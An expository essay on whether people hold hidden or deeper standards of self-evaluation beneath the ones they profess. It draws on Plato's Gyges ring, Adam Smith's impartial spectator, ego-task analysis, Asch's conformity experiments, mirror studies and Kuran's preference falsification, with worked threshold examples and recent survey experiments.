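# Public and Hidden Standards of Self-Evaluation in Human Agents

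## The question, and what "hidden" and "deeper" can mean

Self-evaluation is judging one's own conduct, achievements and character as good or bad. People judge themselves differently in front of others, alone, as members of a group, in a hurry or after a night's sleep. Social psychologists study how an audience changes these judgments, economists and political scientists study why people voice opinions they do not hold, and philosophers ask which of a person's conflicting values count as that person's own. All of this work raises the question of whether a standard that someone hides, has overridden or does not acknowledge can persist beneath the one they profess, and what would show that it does.

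A hypothetical hospital doctor tells her colleagues that she went into medicine for the patients and that prestige does not matter to her. Each year her department fills two posts with the same pay and hours, one with a distinguished title and the other with more time on the wards. At an open meeting, she lets a colleague have the titled post. The next year the department uses a confidential ballot and announces the result as the outcome of a draw, so nobody will learn who asked for which post. This time she asks for the titled post. What is her real standard?

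Whether the doctor's secret ballot revealed one of her standards depends on what a standard is. An evaluative standard is more than a want: it is what a person uses to judge conduct, outcomes or themselves as good or bad. The doctor could want the title the way she wants a second dessert, and think no better of herself for getting it. Prestige is one of her standards only if she thinks better of herself for having it, or feels inferior to people who have it. Her secret choice is good evidence that she wants the title, but weaker evidence that she judges herself by prestige.

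The doctor may also have more than one way of judging herself. A mode of self-assessment is a way of judging oneself that circumstances can switch on, with its own standard and audience. In *Motivational Facets of the Self*, Breckler and Greenwald (1986) present ego-task analysis, a theory that sorts self-evaluations by whether the standard comes from other people, oneself, or a group one belongs to or would like to join. They caution that a person seeking an audience's approval need not share its values. The doctor can try to impress colleagues who despise careerism without despising it herself.

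People use "hidden" in two senses without distinguishing them. A standard can be hidden from others, when the doctor knows what she is after and keeps it to herself, or hidden from the doctor herself, so that she would sincerely deny it. In the second case, she may never have noticed that she uses the standard, or she may have reasons for not wanting to notice.

"Deeper" is more ambiguous than "hidden". A deeper standard can be one that is more persistent, returning when control lapses, for instance when the doctor is tired or rushed. It can be one with more breadth, guiding more of what she does. Or it can be one with more authority, which she would stand by after thinking it over, a test philosophers call reflective endorsement. Suppose the pull of titles comes back at the end of every long shift but affects only her choice of posts, and she dislikes it whenever she thinks about it. Care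 for patients, meanwhile, determines how long she stays at a bedside, which phone calls she returns and what she reads at night. Prestige is then the deeper standard by persistence and the shallower one by breadth and authority. If she later concludes that a title would bring money to a neglected clinic, and that she is right to value it, prestige gains authority without guiding any more of what she does.

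So a bare claim that prestige is what she "really" cares about, deep down, leaves open which of these it asserts. Another reason to distrust the phrase is that when people talk about who someone is deep down, they mostly have something good in mind, as Strohminger, Knobe and Newman find in their research review, *The True Self*. When a deadbeat father becomes a loving one, people credit his true self with the change, but when a loving father becomes a deadbeat, they attribute it to his surface self. People readily accept that bad motives lie inside a person but resist placing them at the core.

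What counts as good also depends on the observer. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the original experiments with 803 Americans. Participants read about someone unlike themselves who had changed, and rated how far the change reflected that person's true self. They gave higher ratings to changes for the better than to changes for the worse. When the changes were political, participants saw more of the true self in those that matched their own politics. This political effect accounted for about 35% of the relevant variation in ratings, compared with an estimate of 4% in the original study. Observers who consider the same two choices by the doctor may therefore attribute whichever trait they admire, ambition or selflessness, to the doctor's true self.

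An observer's sense of having seen the real person is therefore poor evidence of a deeper standard, though none of this shows that people lack such standards. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, quotes a stronger claim from Strohminger and her colleagues, that the idea of authentic parts of the self staying out of view indefinitely "borders on the superstitious". That criticism is fair when applied to an essence that never affects anything. It doesn't apply to a standard that shows up under some conditions and not others, because researchers can look for it under those conditions.

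### Five structures behind the same two choices

At least five different states of mind would lead the doctor to do what she did. We could distinguish them by observing how she responds when someone gives her real anonymity, including on a questionnaire about her motives, allows her time to think, or shows her the minutes of the meeting and the ballot paper side by side.

The simplest is a concealed standard. She measures herself by prestige, knows it, and hides it because her colleagues would think less of her. When her choice is anonymous, she takes the title and admits why. If she has time to think, she only improves her cover story. When she is shown proof of the inconsistency, she is embarrassed but learns nothing new.

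Or she grew up ranking people by their titles, as her parents did, and changed her mind during her training. The change was sincere, but the older evaluation still affects her responses. This is an overridden standard, and psychologists call the resulting pair of evaluations dual attitudes. Haste matters more than secrecy in this case, because she ticked the box at the end of a night shift. Anonymity alone should change little, but with time to think she should choose in line with what she says. If she were shown proof that the older evaluation had affected her choice, she should be surprised and go back to ask for the other post.

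The prediction about time needs a qualification. Fazio and Olson (2013), in *The MODE model*, set out a theory of how attitudes guide behaviour in which deliberation requires motivation as well as opportunity. A doctor with a free afternoon and nobody to answer to has the opportunity to deliberate but may lack the motivation. She could then express her old evaluation on a confidential ballot even when she is in no hurry, and an observer would easily mistake it for a view she had been concealing.

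When the standard is unacknowledged, prestige guides the doctor but she has a motive not to recognise it, perhaps because she thinks that vain doctors are bad doctors. Under anonymity, she takes the title and still denies on the questionnaire that prestige influenced her choice. This anonymous denial distinguishes her from a doctor who is merely keeping a secret. Given time to think, she finds better reasons for her choice, such as the titled post's research budget. If shown proof that prestige guided her, she argues or gets irritated.

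Another possibility is that she is hiding nothing from anyone and has several context-bound standards, all sincerely held, each active in its own setting and none deeper than the rest. Among colleagues she judges herself as a colleague and thinks taking the title would be grabbing, while alone with a ballot paper she judges herself as someone with a career to look after. Greenwald and Breckler (1985), in *To Whom Is the Self Presented?*, give some support to the sincerity of the public standard. They argue that the self people present is usually one they privately accept, and that people are a main audience for their own self-presentation. On this account, anonymity moves her from one setting to another, time to think favours the standard that belongs to the setting where she thinks, and proof of the inconsistency does not trouble her.

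Finally, there may have been no stored standard to consult. A constructed evaluation is a judgment that a person forms when someone asks for it, from whatever is available, such as a colleague's hopeful face or the order of the boxes on the form. Anonymity then shifts her answer about as much as any other change of detail might. Time to think produces a new judgment rather than a more accurate report of an old one. Proof prompts her to put together a consistent position, which she may have dropped by next month.

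Only the accounts of concealed, overridden and unacknowledged standards place one standard beneath another. If the doctor's standards are instead context-bound, or her evaluations are constructed, then someone who asks for her real standard can't get the kind of answer they expect. The five accounts are also compatible, since the same doctor could conceal one thing from her colleagues, fail to acknowledge another, and make up her mind about a third on the way to the meeting.

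### Gyges' ring and Smith's two judges

The case for trusting the ballot is at least as old as Plato's *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC. In it, Glaucon tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd serving the king of Lydia, who finds a gold ring that makes him invisible when he turns it on his finger. He uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one worn by a just man and the other by an unjust man. He says both men would do the same things, because people are just only when they cannot safely be unjust. If a man had the ring and still left other people's property alone, others would privately think him an idiot, though they would praise him in front of one another.

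Plato's Glaucon does not believe this and wants Socrates to show him what is wrong with it. To make the challenge as hard as possible, he adds a second test, which removes the rewards for doing right, whereas the ring removes the penalty for doing wrong. He imagines a man who really is just but whom everyone thinks wicked until the day he dies. If the man seemed just, he would receive honours and rewards, and nobody could know whether he was just for their sake. The doctor has faced only something like the ring. For the second test, her colleagues would have to be convinced that she was a careerist whatever she did, and someone would have to see whether she still gave up the title.

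Glaucon never tested his claim about the ring, but economists have since run a modest version of the experiment many times. Typically, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives more money for some numbers than for others, so no one can catch an individual lie. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, pooled 90 such studies and found that people lie surprisingly little: on average they gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The sums were small, and honesty about a die is only a small part of justice, but the result counts against the claim that everyone is unjust wherever it is safe. New experiments by the same economists pointed to two main motives, wanting to be honest and wanting to be seen as honest. The second can operate even here because the concealment is incomplete. Nobody else sees the roll,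 but somebody reads the report, and a person who claims the best-paid number may look like a liar.

Adam Smith had already based his account of conscience on nearly the same pair of motives in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, first published in 1759 and heavily revised in 1790. He wrote that people want both to be praised and to be praiseworthy; they desire "not only to be loved, but to be lovely". Smith gives each desire its own judge. The "man without", meaning the actual people around us, judges by actual praise and blame. A person can appeal his verdict to the "man within", an imagined impartial spectator who knows the facts and judges by what deserves praise or blame.

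The two courts usually agree, so Smith looks for cases where they must disagree. A woman complimented on a painted complexion ought to feel mortified, since the compliment reminds her what people would think of her real one. Someone who has done wrong still feels ashamed on looking back, even when certain that no one will ever find out, and some criminals whom nobody suspected have confessed to get relief. These last two cases answer Glaucon directly, because the ring hides a wrongdoer only from the man without.

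Smith also saw that a desire for approval can be hard to interpret. People rely on the opinion of others in proportion to their doubts about their own merit, which he thought was why poets suffer over bad reviews and mathematicians hardly notice neglect. The doctor might want prestige as evidence that she is good at her job. But a man who bribes his judges cannot be seeking an honest verdict, and a title she gets by ticking a box doesn't prove that she is skilled. If she wants the title anyway, she wants it at least partly for its own sake.

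Even so, Smith did not think that people could reliably identify the motive. When the love of praise and the love of praiseworthiness blend, the agent may not know their proportions and other people almost never can, so observers guess according to their habits of thought and whether they like the person. Passion also distorts agents' view of themselves while they act. Afterwards, when they could see themselves more coolly, they often look away on purpose because it is so disagreeable to think ill of oneself. Giving the doctor time to think might therefore help her see the standard she acted on, or help her avoid seeing it.

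Smith disagrees with Glaucon most sharply about what solitude does. Glaucon removes the spectators to find out what a man is really like. Smith thought that people alone feel too strongly about whatever concerns themselves, overrating the good they have done and the injuries they have suffered, and that the man within often needs a real spectator to wake him. On that view, the doctor may have used her better judgment at the meeting but not when she filled in her ballot. Strangers who owe her no indulgence do more good than friends, and spectators who share her passions do harm, as Smith thought happened in nations at war and political factions. So a department whose members all wanted the same title would not help her.

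## Judging oneself before different audiences

Smith described two judges, the man without and the man within, and he thought that the company people kept affected which one they heeded. Twentieth-century social psychologists made that idea testable by changing who seemed to be watching, then measuring what people did. Some also doubted that a single self accounted for the changes. In *Is Anyone in Charge?*, Greenwald (1982) argued for what he called the nonunity of the person. Over the next few years, he and Breckler developed ego-task analysis, which links each way of judging oneself to an audience.

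### How an audience supplies a standard

Greenwald and Breckler start with tasks in general. Anyone doing a task has a goal and strategies for reaching it, and both depend partly on the situation and partly on the person. In their example of golf, the rules, the course layout and the other players' scores affect a golfer's goal, but so do the golfer's preferences, since one player cares about hitting the ball far and another about good form. Strategy depends on where the ball has landed and on which strokes the golfer has practised.

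An ego task is one on which people's sense of their own worth depends. Its goal is a favourable evaluation from an audience that matters to them. People put this goal ahead of most others, and reaching it does not end the task. Someone who has won her colleagues' respect, for example, still wants it the following week.

Situation and personality together determine which audience matters most to people at a given moment, and people judge themselves by that audience's standard. They then choose a strategy to suit. Greenwald and Breckler distinguish three facets of the self by their audience: the public facet (other people), the private facet (oneself), and the collective facet (one's group). They add a more primitive "diffuse" facet that has no audience.

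| Facet | Basis for self-evaluation | What brings it out | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse | Pleasant feelings | Anonymity in a group, intoxication | Breaking norms |
| Public | Other people's approval | Performing alone before an audience, a camera, public failure | Conforming, obeying, moderating one's opinions |
| Private | Internal standards | Privacy, a mirror, a replay of one's performance, private failure | Independence, defiance, resisting persuasion |
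| Collective | A group's goals, adopted as one's own | A close-knit group, a shared goal, a reminder of membership | Cooperating with the group |

The public and collective facets both involve other people, but their effects should differ in how long they last. Breckler and Greenwald connect them to the psychologist Herbert Kelman's account of social influence. People who comply to win a reward or escape a punishment do so only while the person who can reward or punish them is around, whereas people who act as members of a group they identify with can carry on when nobody is there. If the doctor would give up the titled post only to please the head of her department, she should lose interest in doing so once the head has left the room. If she would give it up as a loyal member of the department, she might well make the same choice on a secret ballot.

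Psychologists had found that anonymous people sometimes act without restraint and sometimes behave unusually alike. The diffuse facet helps explain the difference. Greenwald and Breckler argue that a darkened room or a lot of alcohol weakens people's internal standards without replacing them, whereas a uniform or a crowd of home supporters replaces those standards with the group's.

A man whom nobody can identify may be following his private standard, his group's, or none at all, which is a problem for Glaucon's argument from the ring of Gyges. If the man steals while the ring hides him, he may have stopped judging himself, and the theft would then reveal little about the standard he normally uses.

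Private standards may themselves come from other people. Greenwald and Breckler think that children first want approval from parents and other significant people, then adopt those people's standards and apply them when alone, and only later adopt the goals of groups. They acknowledge that other psychologists think the private self develops before the public one.

### Asch's experiment as a conflict between audiences

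In the 1950s Solomon Asch sat a participant among several other people and asked each of them in turn to judge the lengths of some lines. The others were working for Asch, and on certain trials they all gave the same blatantly wrong answer before the participant answered.

According to Greenwald and Breckler, the participant has three audiences and cannot please them all. The group can reach consensus only if the participant agrees with it. To satisfy the inner audience, which is the participant's own judgment, the participant must reject an answer that is obviously wrong. The experimenter is also watching, and the participant has to guess what the experimenter would like.

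Asch's variations on the experiment fit this account. People who judged the lines without hearing a majority were right on almost every trial, so the task was easy. Participants who heard a majority give a wrong answer repeated it about a third of the time. When Asch let participants write their answers down privately, they followed the majority much less often.

The participants' later explanations fit the theory less neatly. One who conformed had been worrying about Asch's graph and told him, "I wanted to make your results better", which is the public facet with the experimenter as the audience. Those who yielded on two trials or fewer knew they were defying a majority but thought it important to think for themselves. Many of those who yielded more were, in Asch's words, "trying desperately to merge in the group in order not to appear peculiar". That could be the collective facet, if they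 wanted to belong, or the public facet, if they only feared what the group would think, and Breckler and Greenwald accept both readings. If any answer can be matched to some audience afterwards, the theory explains very little unless researchers can predict whom a particular participant will try to please.

David McClelland and colleagues studied achievement motivation, which they understood as a drive to surpass one's own standards of excellence. In 1953 they reanalysed results from some of the participants in Asch's conformity experiments and found that 87% of those high in achievement motivation were independent, while 87% of those low in it yielded. Ego-task analysis would predict a difference in this direction, because people used to satisfying an inner audience should resist an outer one.

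The split is very clear, but it comes from only part of Asch's sample, and McClelland's team was working with results that already existed. People high in achievement motivation may also trust their own eyes more. If so, they would be surer of the answer, but not necessarily more concerned with an inner audience. Smith's mathematicians similarly ignored neglect because they were sure of their work.

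Asch was never certain whether the people who conformed knew their answers were wrong or whether the group had changed how the lines looked to them, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *How Others Influence Our Behavior*. In 2005 Gregory Berns and colleagues scanned people's brains during a similar experiment with a mental rotation task and found some evidence that a group can change perception. If it does, someone who conforms may be satisfying the inner audience as well, and would have no hidden disagreement to express in private.

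The conformity is real, whatever explains it. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated Asch's experiment with Swiss students and again found that participants gave the wrong answer on about a third of the critical trials.

### Mirrors, cameras and conflicting standards

Asch's participants faced all their audiences at once. Other researchers tried to bring out one audience at a time, usually with a mirror. In 1972 Shelley Duval and Robert Wicklund proposed that people who focus their attention on themselves automatically compare themselves with a standard and feel bad if they fall short. They can then try to improve or get away from whatever is drawing their attention to themselves. Silvia and Duval (2001), in *Objective Self-Awareness Theory*, count over a hundred experiments in which self-awareness led people to try to meet a standard.

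Early researchers used mirrors, cameras and audiences almost interchangeably, since all of them make people think about themselves. Researchers then began to find differences in their effects. Breckler and Greenwald cite one experiment in which a camera made people more likely to conform and another in which a small mirror made them more resistant to persuasion. Isenberg (1990), in *The Self-Awareness Experience and Perception of Internal States*, describes several more. People's palms sweated more in front of an audience and less in front of a mirror. When a camera was running, people asked to draw a letter E on their own foreheads tended to draw it so that an onlooker could read it.

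None of this shows which standard people were using, because the same behavior usually meets both a person's private standard and the socially approved one. A student who doesn't cheat when seated in front of a mirror may be following her own rule or society's. To find out which standard people use, an experimenter needs to study people whose private standards conflict with society's.

Two of the mirror studies that Isenberg cites used students who had said on questionnaires that they either condoned or opposed punishment. Each student then chose the strength of electric shocks for a man who gave wrong answers in a sham learning task. With a mirror in the room, students who condoned punishment chose stronger shocks than those who opposed it. Without the mirror, their questionnaire answers made no difference.

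In 1982, William Froming, Rex Walker and Kevin Lopyan studied people whose own attitude to punishment conflicted with what they thought society expected. Some acted in front of a mirror and others in front of an audience that was there to evaluate them. According to Isenberg's summary, the mirror moved people's behaviour towards their own attitude, while the audience moved it towards society's expectation. The researchers found the same pattern in a conceptual replication, which tests the same idea by a different procedure.

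This is the clearest demonstration that a change of audience can change the standard a person acts on. The idea that being watched makes people try harder or behave better does not easily explain the result, since either effect should have pushed both groups the same way. But the result shows only what people did, not whether they also judged themselves by the standard they followed.

The mirror does not cleanly isolate one standard either. Frederick Gibbons and Rex Wright gave people fake survey results showing that their peers held the opposite attitude to their own. Participants in front of a mirror shifted towards their peers, as they might before an audience, while participants without one did not. But the mirror group's reported attitudes also correlated more closely with what they had said before the experiment. Gibbons and Wright concluded that the mirror had made both standards,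 the peers' and the participants' own, more prominent. Wiekens and Stapel (2008), in *The Mirror and I*, object that nobody had directly measured what the mirror brought to mind. Stapel later admitted to fabricating data, so their own experiments are best ignored, but the objection doesn't depend on them.

A mirror can also lead people to revise a standard. Silvia and Duval describe an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues in which participants divided a pleasant task and a neutral task between themselves and another person. The experimenters told half of them that most people considered it most moral to give the other person the pleasant task. The mirror increased the proportion of these participants who gave it away. Nobody who faced the mirror without having heard the statement gave the pleasant task away, and only 25% of this group said afterwards that doing so would have been the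 most moral choice, compared with nearly 92% of those who faced the mirror and had heard the statement.

Silvia and Duval infer that the self-aware participants who had kept the pleasant task changed their moral standard to match what they had done. This is plausible, but the other group had learned from the statement which answer was moral, which could explain some of the gap. If the inference is right, people asked for their private standard in front of a mirror may report one they adopted only minutes earlier.

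Another way to switch audiences is to change who will see the answers. People who expect to hear a persuasive speech often shift their opinion towards it in advance. One explanation is that they don't want to look gullible when the speech wins them over. Consistent with this, participants in an earlier study returned to their original opinion when they learned there would be no speech. In 1984, Cathy McFarland, Michael Ross and Michael Conway compared public with private answers. Breckler and Greenwald report that people reverted only when they answered publicly. The persistence of the shift in private suggests that participants had persuaded themselves.

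Both the private and the public answers changed, but only the public ones changed back. This goes against the usual assumption that private answers show a person's real opinion and so stay stable while public answers vary.

People generally put less effort into a group task when no one can tell who did what, an effect psychologists call social loafing, but there are exceptions. Brickner, Harkins and Ostrom asked students to evaluate a proposal for compulsory final-year exams. The loafing disappeared when the exams were supposedly about to begin at the students' own college. Breckler and Greenwald suggest that the personal stakes had engaged the private facet of the self, though the students may simply have cared about the exams.

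### Particular judges and different people

A camera stands for an audience in general, but most people care about certain judges more than others. For a 1990 paper, *Priming relationship schemas*, Mark Baldwin, Suzanne Carrell and David Lopez showed psychology graduate students a face too briefly for them to notice it. The students rated their own research ideas lower after the scowling face of their department's chair than after the approving face of someone else. In a second study, Catholic women rated themselves lower after being shown the pope looking disapproving, but a disapproving stranger had no such effect.

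These participants had no audience to impress and did not know they had been reminded of one. If the finding is sound, people can judge themselves by someone else's standard even in complete privacy. But psychologists have had trouble reproducing many effects of such unnoticed cues, so the two studies are better read as an illustration of the idea than as proof.

Tory Higgins's self-discrepancy theory of 1987 includes the same idea. He distinguished ideals, the attributes a person would like to have, from oughts, the attributes they have a duty to have. Either can come from the person's own standpoint or someone else's, such as a parent's. The doctor could hold a modest ideal for herself while remaining aware of her father's ideal of a daughter with a distinguished title.

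Higgins thought each kind of shortfall produced its own emotions. In Silvia and Duval's summary, people feel dejected when they fall short of their own ideals, and ashamed and embarrassed when they fall short of another person's. Falling short of an ought makes them agitated, and also anxious when the ought is someone else's. An observer might therefore be able to tell which standard the doctor was using from how she felt after losing the title. But this is not yet a dependable test, because other theorists predict only that people feel better or worse, and Silvia and Duval report widespread disagreement about which emotions follow from which standards.

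Everyday guilt can come from either kind of standard. In their study of guilty pleasures, Togans and McConnell (2026) cite earlier work by Goffin and Cova in which people used the term for things they enjoyed despite a conflict with their personal values or with social expectations. A man watching a trashy programme alone may feel the same guilt whether he thinks it beneath him or imagines what his friends would say.

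People also differ in how readily they adapt to an audience. Mark Snyder's 1974 self-monitoring scale measures how much people watch for social cues and adjust how they present themselves. Low scorers express what they feel whatever the setting, and Snyder and a colleague described such a person as having a "principled self". The label is flattering, but low scorers may have bad principles, and high scorers may sincerely believe that considerate people adapt to their company.

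A related questionnaire, by Allan Fenigstein, Michael Scheier and Arnold Buss, measures public and private self-consciousness separately. A person can score high on both, agreeing with "I'm concerned about what other people think of me" and "I reflect about myself a lot." In the studies Breckler and Greenwald review, people high in public self-consciousness moderated their opinions more before a discussion, and people high in private self-consciousness better resisted group pressure.

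Private self-consciousness also seems to affect how closely people's opinions follow their values. *Private Self-Consciousness as a Moderator of the Relationship Between Value Orientations* examined authoritarianism, individualism and views on physician-assisted suicide. Values and opinions were consistent among people who scored high in private self-consciousness but unrelated among those who scored low. An observer who infers people's values from their opinions may therefore do well with high scorers but no better than chance with low scorers.

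### How well the evidence has held up

Greenwald and Breckler wrote in 1985 that their theory's success in explaining how persons and situations interact was "far from established". A year later, they wrote that they could not easily tell how selectively they had chosen supportive evidence. Nobody had yet developed a measure of how strongly a person is disposed towards each of the four ego tasks, and social psychologists had done very little research on the collective task.

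Wicklund and Gollwitzer soon rejected the distinction between public and private self-awareness outright in *The fallacy of the private-public self-focus distinction* (1987), although Wicklund had helped to found the field. A reply, *The Blind Men and the Elephant*, accused the critics of examining the literature selectively.

Isenberg's own experiment did not support the distinction. She assigned 166 women to five conditions designed to heighten self-awareness in different ways and asked them, before and afterwards, about their bodily sensations, moods and thoughts. She expected the changes to differ between conditions, but they did not. She thought problems with the statistical analysis might explain this. Her study also measured what people noticed in themselves, whereas Froming's measured what they did when two standards conflicted. Even so, if mirrors and audiences direct attention to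 different parts of the self, she should have found some difference.

A deeper gap concerns how people select a standard. Silvia and Duval give the example of new parents who ask a friend what she thinks of their ugly baby. She values honesty but also wants to spare their feelings, and making her self-aware will not help her decide which to act on. Experimenters usually avoid this problem by supplying a standard or recruiting people who already hold one. According to ego-task analysis, the audience also matters, but that may not settle the friend's choice, because the parents are her only audience and may want both the truth and a compliment.

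Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018), in *Does observability affect prosociality?*, found across more than a hundred studies that people behave somewhat more generously when others can observe them, though the average effect is small. Some early experiments suggested that a picture of a pair of eyes also makes people more generous, but Northover, Pedersen, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity*, pooled the studies in two meta-analyses and found no such effect. Cañigueral and Hamilton, in *Effects of being watched on self-referential processing, self-awareness and prosocial behaviour*, call the cognitive mechanisms behind the effects of being watched poorly understood.

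There is good evidence that majorities sway people and that real observers change behaviour a little. There is less evidence for the more specific claim that people apply their own standard in front of a mirror and society's in front of an audience. It rests mainly on a few experiments from around 1980, of which Froming's is the best. The claim may well be true, and it deserves a large modern replication in which researchers select people with conflicting standards, as Froming did, and also ask them how they judge themselves.

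If such a replication succeeded completely, it would show that one person can have several standards available and that a change of audience can change which one she follows. It would not show that the standard prompted by the mirror is the deeper one, because a concealed standard, context-bound standards or constructed evaluations could each lead the doctor to choose differently at the meeting and on the ballot.

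To show that one standard lies beneath another, a researcher would have to find that the first still affects someone who is acting on the second. Gibbons and Wright's experiment comes closest, because people in front of the mirror moved towards their peers while their answers tracked their earlier attitudes more closely than before. But people who gave weight to both standards, with neither beneath the other, would have answered the same way.

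## Professing in public what one does not hold in private

People who knowingly say what they do not believe are the clearest case of two standards existing at once, because they could report both. The economist Timur Kuran named this preference falsification, the subject of his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. In a passage quoted on the economics website Econlib, he defines a private preference as what a person "would express in the absence of social pressures". A public preference is the one the person conveys to others, and people falsify when they choose one that differs from their private preference.

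Duffy and Lafky (2018), in *Living a Lie*, explain that Kuran uses "preference falsification" to mean lies that people tell to fit in with what they take to be the majority, but dislike telling. A guest who praises a dull dinner out of kindness is not falsifying her preferences in this sense, and neither is a man who has deceived himself, since he isn't knowingly hiding anything.

### Kuran's three kinds of utility

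Kuran imagines a person choosing which position to declare on an issue, on a scale from 0 to 100. Rasmusen (1996), in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, gives the example of someone who wants society to choose 30. Intrinsic utility comes from the outcome, so it is highest if society chooses 30. Reputational utility comes from how other people react to the declared position, and may be highest at 70. Expressive utility comes from speaking one's mind, and Kuran assumes that it also peaks at 30. Someone who cares about all three will probably declare a position between 30 and 70.

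Intrinsic utility, the benefit a person gets from the outcome itself, affects what people say only if saying it can change the outcome. In a national election, the result will almost certainly be the same whatever one voter does, so she gets the same intrinsic utility whether she lies or is honest. For this reason, *Threshold Disclosure in Collective Decisions* (Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht, 2026) includes intrinsic utility in its model of voting but treats it as a constant. The voter's choice then depends mainly on how she weighs reputation against honesty. Even if she cares passionately about an issue, the hope of changing the outcome gives her no reason to speak up.

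The doctor's department is too small for that. If she asks for the titled post at the open meeting, she may well get it, so she still has to weigh intrinsic utility. If she was concealing a wish for the title, her reputation must have mattered more to her than the title and her honesty combined.

Rasmusen points out that people in small groups may also misstate their views, exaggerating or moderating them to pull the decision their way. He doubts that expressive utility always favours honesty. Many people don't care about expressing themselves, and someone who wants to stand out among people whose position is 30 might be tempted to say theirs is 100.

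### How public opinion can flip while private opinion stays still

A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, has only two options, A and B, and nobody can affect which one wins. Reputation pays each person 10 times the share of the public that supports the option they profess. Misstating one's view costs 4. If S is the share publicly supporting A, someone who privately favours B gets 10S − 4 from professing A and 10(1 − S) from professing B. She therefore falsifies when

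10(2S − 1) > 4, which means S > 70%.

If 80% of the public supports A, a person who privately prefers B gets 8 − 4 = 4 from professing A and only 2 from professing B, so she lies. If 60% supports A, she gets 6 − 4 = 2 from professing A and 4 from professing B, so she tells the truth. Kuran uses the term "political threshold" for the level of public support at which she switches.

In a group of 100 people, 75 might privately favour B and 25 privately favour A, while all 100 profess A. Nobody has a reason to be the first to change. But if 31 of the B supporters spoke up together, public support for A would fall to 69%, and the other 44 would then profess B too. The sincere supporters of A would now face a 75% majority for B, which is enough to make them profess B as well. Public support for B would then be unanimous, although nobody's private preference had changed.

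The 31 need not act together if people differ in how much they mind lying. Suppose a scandal makes ten B supporters unwilling to lie at any price, while the others have the costs in this table:

| B supporters | Cost of misstating | Speak up when public support for A is below | Public support for A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | More than 10 | Any level | 90% |
| 12 | 9 | 95% | 78% |
| 10 | 6 | 80% | 68% |
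| 43 | 4 | 70% | 25% |

Each group's honesty makes it worthwhile for the next group to be honest. But if the burden of lying were 4 instead of 6 for three of the ten people in the third row, public support for A would stop falling at 71%, and 46 people would keep lying. Before the scandal, an observer could not have told the two populations apart, because everyone in both professed A.

Kuran used thresholds to interpret attitudes to communism in Eastern Europe, caste in India and affirmative action in the United States. Rasmusen regrets that the formal model is less prominent in the chapters on these cases. The cases show how preference falsification could have worked, but they are a weak test of the model because it is hard to establish what people privately thought at the time.

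Duffy and Lafky avoided that problem by assigning private preferences in a laboratory at the University of California, Irvine. They put 288 students into groups of 12 and privately told each student whether they were an X-type or a Y-type. In every round, all 12 publicly chose X or Y, and an option paid more when more people chose it. A unanimous choice paid $9 to students whose type it matched. Students of the other type got $3 in half the groups and $6.43 in the other half, where the higher payment increased the pressure to conform. Everyone began as an X-type, and one student at a time became a Y-type until all 12 had changed.

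Students chose against their own type about 10% of the time under weak pressure and 24% to 31% under strong pressure. All 12 groups under weak pressure switched to Y. Under strong pressure, 10 of the 12 groups switched, starting later but finishing faster. Members of the other two almost always chose X, even when all of them preferred Y. Each had good reason to conform, since doing so paid $6.43 and choosing Y alone would have paid 75 cents.

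People often explain unpopular norms by pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately reject a norm but each believes the others accept it. This cannot fully explain one of the two stuck groups, because its members knew that exactly one person changed type in each round and could work out by the 13th round that everyone preferred Y. They still needed some reason to expect the others to move.

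However, Duffy and Lafky assigned the hidden preferences to their players. Their game shows what people do when they have such a preference, but not how common these preferences are outside the laboratory.

### What students say when others can see

Experimenters can study opinions that people already hold by varying who will see their answers. Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, did this with 1,699 students at the University of California's Santa Barbara and San Diego campuses, in three waves between 2019 and 2023. The students rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed with sensitive statements on topics such as reparations for slavery and the deportation of illegal immigrants, and with less sensitive ones on topics such as school uniforms.

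Braghieri told a randomly chosen half of the students that their answers would be anonymous. He told the rest that about 200 fellow students would see their individual answers and that the laboratory's system already held their names. In San Diego, the students in this second group also saw their own names on the screen.

Students in the public condition shifted slightly towards the views more acceptable on campus. On the eight sensitive statements common to all three waves, Braghieri found average shifts of 0.11 to 0.33 points on the 0-to-10 scale. The overall shift was about 0.13 standard deviations, roughly half the size of the effect in the first wave alone. Answers to the less sensitive statements hardly changed.

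The loss of information was much larger. Orlando's *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, a summary from Braghieri's university, Bocconi, reports that public statements were 30% to 50% less informative than private ones. The measure, mutual information, is how much knowing someone's answers reduces uncertainty about something else, such as their political party.

Before the survey, the San Diego students had also decided how much of a possible $100 prize they would give to Athlete Ally, a charity that advocates for including transgender women in women's sports. If an observer compared the answers about transgender athletes from one student who promised money and one who did not, they would correctly identify the donor about 83% of the time using private answers and 73% using public ones. Guessing would work 50% of the time.

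A small average shift can make answers so much less informative because students differ in how much they care about their image. If everyone inflated their answers equally, a listener could subtract the inflation. But when a student says 8, she may mean 8, or she may privately think 5 and care a lot about what her classmates think. Braghieri calls this scrambling. The pressure also affected political groups differently. Braghieri reported in a 2021 working paper that, in the first wave, the gap between the opinions of liberals and those of moderates and conservatives was one and a half times as large in private as in public.

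In autumn 2025, Braghieri and colleagues asked 298 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley, to vote on whether the university should allow transgender women to compete in women's collegiate sports. They told the students that the Chancellor's office would receive the totals. About 80% of the students thought a vote in favour was the more socially acceptable choice. One group voted anonymously, while another knew that the other participants in their group would receive a list of names and votes.

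A third group used a new procedure, threshold voting. After voting, each student chose what share of voters would have to agree with them before their vote appeared beside their name.

| Share of participants | Anonymous | Public | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted against | 43.4% | 22.9% | 42.5% |
| Voted in favour | 34.9% | 40.0% | 40.2% |
| Abstained | 21.7% | 37.1% | 17.2% |

Making the vote public changed the result from a majority against the proposal to a majority in favour. Opposition fell by about 20 percentage points, while abstention rose by 15 and support by only 5. This suggests that abstaining did more than lying to change the result, although these are net changes and some supporters may have abstained too. The simplified model above leaves out abstention.

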